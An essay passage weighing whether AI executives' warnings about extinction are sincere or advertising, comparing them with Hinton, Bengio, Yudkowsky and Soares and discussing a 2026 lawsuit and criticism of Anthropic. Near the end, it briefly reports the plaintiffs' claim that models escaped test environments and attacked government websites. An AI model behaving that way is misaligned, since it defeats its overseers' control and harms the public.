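The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, people read news headlines and then rated how much various risks worried them. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, while others described its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a Zurich research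 initiative.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants cared more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

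Hoes seems unsympathetic to the people her result helps. In her summary of the paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, she calls the long-term fears "sci-fi doom". The post objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have run against the finding.

A later study supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on public opinion and tested messages about AI. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not moved people to sustained action, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. If warnings of extinction are that weak, they are unlikely to be crowding out people's other concerns about AI, and they may not be very good advertising to the general public either.

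But these studies are about ordinary people's worries, and a person can worry about several things at once, whereas a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a researcher can write only so many papers. In a 2024 essay summarized in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study the latest fashionable invention instead of anything that is hurting people now. A few headlines in an online survey can't show whether that happens. Most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did think companies steer the debate among officials.

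Suleyman defended his choice of subject in the VentureBeat interview by saying that plenty of people were already working on present harms like algorithmic bias, and that he was filling a gap. That is a fair reason, but a less satisfactory one from someone who had spent a decade inside DeepMind and Google and could have described how they handled such harms.

### A true forecast can still be an advertisement

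Suppose a locksmith tells the residents of a street that burglaries are rising. He wants to sell locks, so he might say this whether or not it was true. If police figures confirm the rise, his warning was true, and it was also better advertising than a false one, because customers who check will trust him next time.

AI companies can profit from warnings and forecasts that are also true. Microsoft sells security software as well as AI, so it benefits when customers hear that AI is helping hackers. The NCSC sells neither, and it gives the same warning. Suleyman gave his forecast about professional tasks to a newspaper whose readers buy office software for large companies. Those readers would have even more reason to buy such software if his forecast came true.

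Once a forecast's date arrives, readers can check it against what happened and ignore the sales motive. Anthropic did not build the Remote Labor Index, for example, so its interest in a good score doesn't change what counts as one.

The motive still affects which true things an executive mentions. Suleyman could have told the *Financial Times* in February that AI would soon match professionals at most tasks and that most offices would take years to make much use of it. Both might prove accurate, but only the first would help sell Copilot.

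## The same warnings from people with other interests

One way to judge how much self-interest explains is to check whether people without an AI company give the same warnings. Another is to compare executives with similar stakes. If they disagree about the danger, their stakes can't fully explain what they say.

### People with no AI company to protect

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, worked part-time at Google for a decade. He left in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have been acting out of resentment. But his reason for leaving suggests that people inside AI companies hold back some of what they think. He also told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, which a scientist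 who only wanted to protect his reputation would be unlikely to say.

Hinton later put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Amodei may have included disasters short of extinction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the estimate from Amodei, an executive, doesn't look wildly inflated beside the one from Hinton, a retired scientist.

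Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio and Hinton became prominent for warning about AI, while LeCun, who worked for Meta, dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity's existence. Three people can't prove much, but the only one speaking as an employee of a large AI company played down the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the problem for more than 20 years. They argue that because engineers grow modern AI through training and don't choose its goals directly, a superintelligent AI would almost certainly end up with goals that leave no room for people. They say it would then be too capable for anyone to stop.

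All four agree with Suleyman that AI could escape human control, and his admission that nobody has a reassuring answer about superintelligence would fit easily into Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They disagree with him about what to do. He concludes that Microsoft should build a safer kind of superintelligence, and Schmidt wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the work everywhere. It would forbid running more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and governments would have to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules. Schmidt has also written about countries bombing data centers, but he presented the threat as a way to keep competition stable.

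Hinton and Bengio are less certain of disaster, but they too have asked for more than the executives. In 2024 both supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In October 2025 both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Hinton has also said companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety, while Suleyman suggested a fifth of research budgets.

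The gap narrowed in September 2026, when several chief executives called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Amodei and another Anthropic founder, Jared Kaplan, joined more than 1,000 AI workers in supporting an international effort to develop methods of slowing frontier AI. An executive can support this effort and still keep building until those methods exist.

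The executives made these calls soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that staff there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He spoke with inside knowledge and gave up his job to do so, and none of the executives did both in writing their books.

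### What the independent warners have to gain

People who warn about AI but don't run a technology company also have interests. Yudkowsky has staked his reputation on this danger for more than two decades, and admitting he was wrong would be painful. His institute depends on donations, and people give more to prevent a catastrophe they believe in. He and Soares also had a book to sell.

Some of them, and some of their donors, have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given money to Yudkowsky's institute. He also led Anthropic's first big funding round and invested early in DeepMind. Bengio started a safety nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences. Hinton invested early in Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

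But these people's interests don't explain their warnings the way critics say the executives' interests explain theirs. Somebody who wants governments to shut down AI development isn't advertising an AI product, and the treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would destroy most of the value of Tallinn's AI shares. The hype charge might explain why Suleyman warns, but a critic would need a different explanation for Yudkowsky and another for Hinton. It is simpler to suppose that most of these people believe what they say.

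The people giving these warnings could all be sincere and still be wrong, especially since they didn't reach their views independently. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized, and the same arguments have circulated among these people ever since. Agreement between Yudkowsky and a DeepMind founder is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Hinton's change of mind is probably stronger evidence, because he had spent most of his career thinking that dangerous AI was a long way off, and says the progress of the models themselves alarmed him.

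### Who signed the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked people to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that Hinton and Bengio headed the list and that LeCun did not sign. The organizers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

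Suleyman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* as chief executive of Inflection, just over three months before *The Coming Wave* came out. The listed signatories do not include Schmidt or his co-authors Kissinger, Huttenlocher and Mundie. This is only weak evidence of what Schmidt believed, since he may have disliked the wording or never been asked to sign, but it fits his opposition to a pause that spring.

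The people on the list have a wide range of stakes in AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did at least six of Anthropic's seven founders and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Torsten Reil, who helps run the German military AI company Helsing, also signed, so running a defense business doesn't necessarily stop an executive from warning about extinction. Most of the signatories work at universities and nonprofits, including Yudkowsky, Soares and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

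Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures on the list had not signed that spring's letter asking for a six-month pause. Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but the one-sentence statement he later signed had no technical detail. The pause would have stopped OpenAI's work on its next model, whereas the statement did not ask anyone to act. The statement shows that concern about extinction was widespread among AI researchers, but it is poor evidence of what the executives would give up because of that concern.

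### The same company and a happier book

Reid Hoffman is the best comparison for Suleyman because they founded Inflection together. In March 2023 Hoffman published *Impromptu*, a cheerful book about AI that he wrote with the help of GPT-4. Suleyman published his warning six months later. Both men had a stake in Inflection attracting investors and customers, but they chose nearly opposite subjects.

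Hoffman returned to his theme in *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato. They divide opinion about AI into four camps. "Doomers" expect extinction, "gloomers" worry about more immediate harms such as job losses and bias, and "zoomers" want companies to go as fast as possible with few rules. Hoffman puts himself among the "bloomers", who are hopeful but want the public to help steer. He argues that companies should release AI early to many people and correct its faults as they appear.

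Hoffman's advice serves his interests as a Microsoft director and AI investor well, because early release brings in customers and makes regulators less likely to hold up a product. If critics can suspect Suleyman's warnings because of Inflection, they should be at least as suspicious of Hoffman's reassurance. Still, Hoffman takes some risks seriously, and he praised *The Coming Wave* warmly.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data analysis software and earns about half its revenue from governments. He wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025) with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. They complain that Silicon Valley wastes its best engineers on shopping and advertising apps when it should be helping to defend the country, including by building AI weapons. They argue that America's enemies won't stop to debate whether to build such weapons, but they don't say the weapons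 are harmless.

John Ganz, reviewing Karp's book for Bloomberg, dismissed it as corporate sales material. In *The Washington Post*, the conservative columnist George Will took it seriously as cultural criticism and compared it to Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind*. Both reactions are reasonable. Readers can judge Karp's complaint about wasted talent for themselves, but the remedy he proposes is more of what Palantir already does.

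Karp's argument is very similar to Schmidt's, and both men sell to the Pentagon. Hoffman and Suleyman shared a company, but their messages differ. So an author's business interest seems to be a poor guide to how frightened he sounds and a better guide to what he recommends. Suleyman wants responsible people to build AI, Hoffman wants companies to release it, and Schmidt and Karp want the military to buy it. Each recommendation includes a role for the author's own business. Among the authors compared here, only Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no such business, wrote a book telling the whole industry to stop.

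Since many executives don't warn, the probabilities in the earlier worked example (0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it isn't) both look too high. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.3 instead. One executive's warning would then raise a reader's belief in the danger from 20% to 29%, about the same as before. But a reader who also hears a second executive decline to warn should come down again:

0.25 × (0.5/0.3) × (0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.30

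Odds of 0.30 are a probability of about 23%. These numbers are invented too, and they treat the two executives as independent. But if we use them, someone who read Suleyman and Hoffman together, and counted only that one warned and the other reassured, would end up with almost the same estimate he started with. Hinton and Coxon should change his estimate more.

### Warnings in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

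The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community. To show the danger, they cite the companies' own leaders on AI's potential to destroy civilization. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that these leaders include Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. The plaintiffs also describe models that escaped from test environments and attacked government websites. They will probably need evidence of such incidents more, because an executive's guess about the future doesn't prove that his product is dangerous now.

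Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. In September, Florida had made a similar request, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Warning the public exposed the executives to this lawsuit. That makes the warnings a little more like testimony against interest, but only if the executives expected to be sued, and Musk can hardly have expected this case when he talked to Fox News about "civilization destruction" in 2023. They might also have been sued if they had kept quiet. Meta is a defendant although LeCun ridiculed such fears while he worked there. The plaintiffs did not sue Microsoft, Suleyman or Schmidt, but Schmidt has owned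 shares in Alphabet and Anthropic, and a halt would make any he still holds worth much less.

In the filing for its sale of shares to the public that month, Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety might bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company also said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such documents partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out, which gives them a self-interested legal reason to be pessimistic. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*.

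### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving rules, and using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

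*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) details the organizers' case. They say Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The organizers also say it lobbied to weaken safety bills, though it ended up supporting some of them. The broken commitment is the more serious charge, since a promise to pause alone would have distinguished Anthropic from a company that only talks about danger.

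An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remains true to its vision of a "race to the top on safety". Anthropic wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety too. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic can point out that OpenAI followed its example by giving access to outside evaluators. But it doesn't explain why a company that still fears self-improving AI should give up its promise to pause.

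The accusers have interests too. The signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes free models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, an Anthropic investor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

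The signatories also disagree about the danger. Steven Pinker has long argued that fears of AI taking over are misplaced, while Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Both can call Anthropic a hypocrite, but the company is reckless only if Soares is right. If Pinker is right, it is mostly guilty of misleading advertising.

Soares, the physicist Max Tegmark and the law professor Laurence Tribe signed the same one-sentence statement as Amodei in 2023, then signed a document opposing his company in 2026. Nothing suggests that they have stopped believing the 2023 statement, but they no longer trust Anthropic to act on it.
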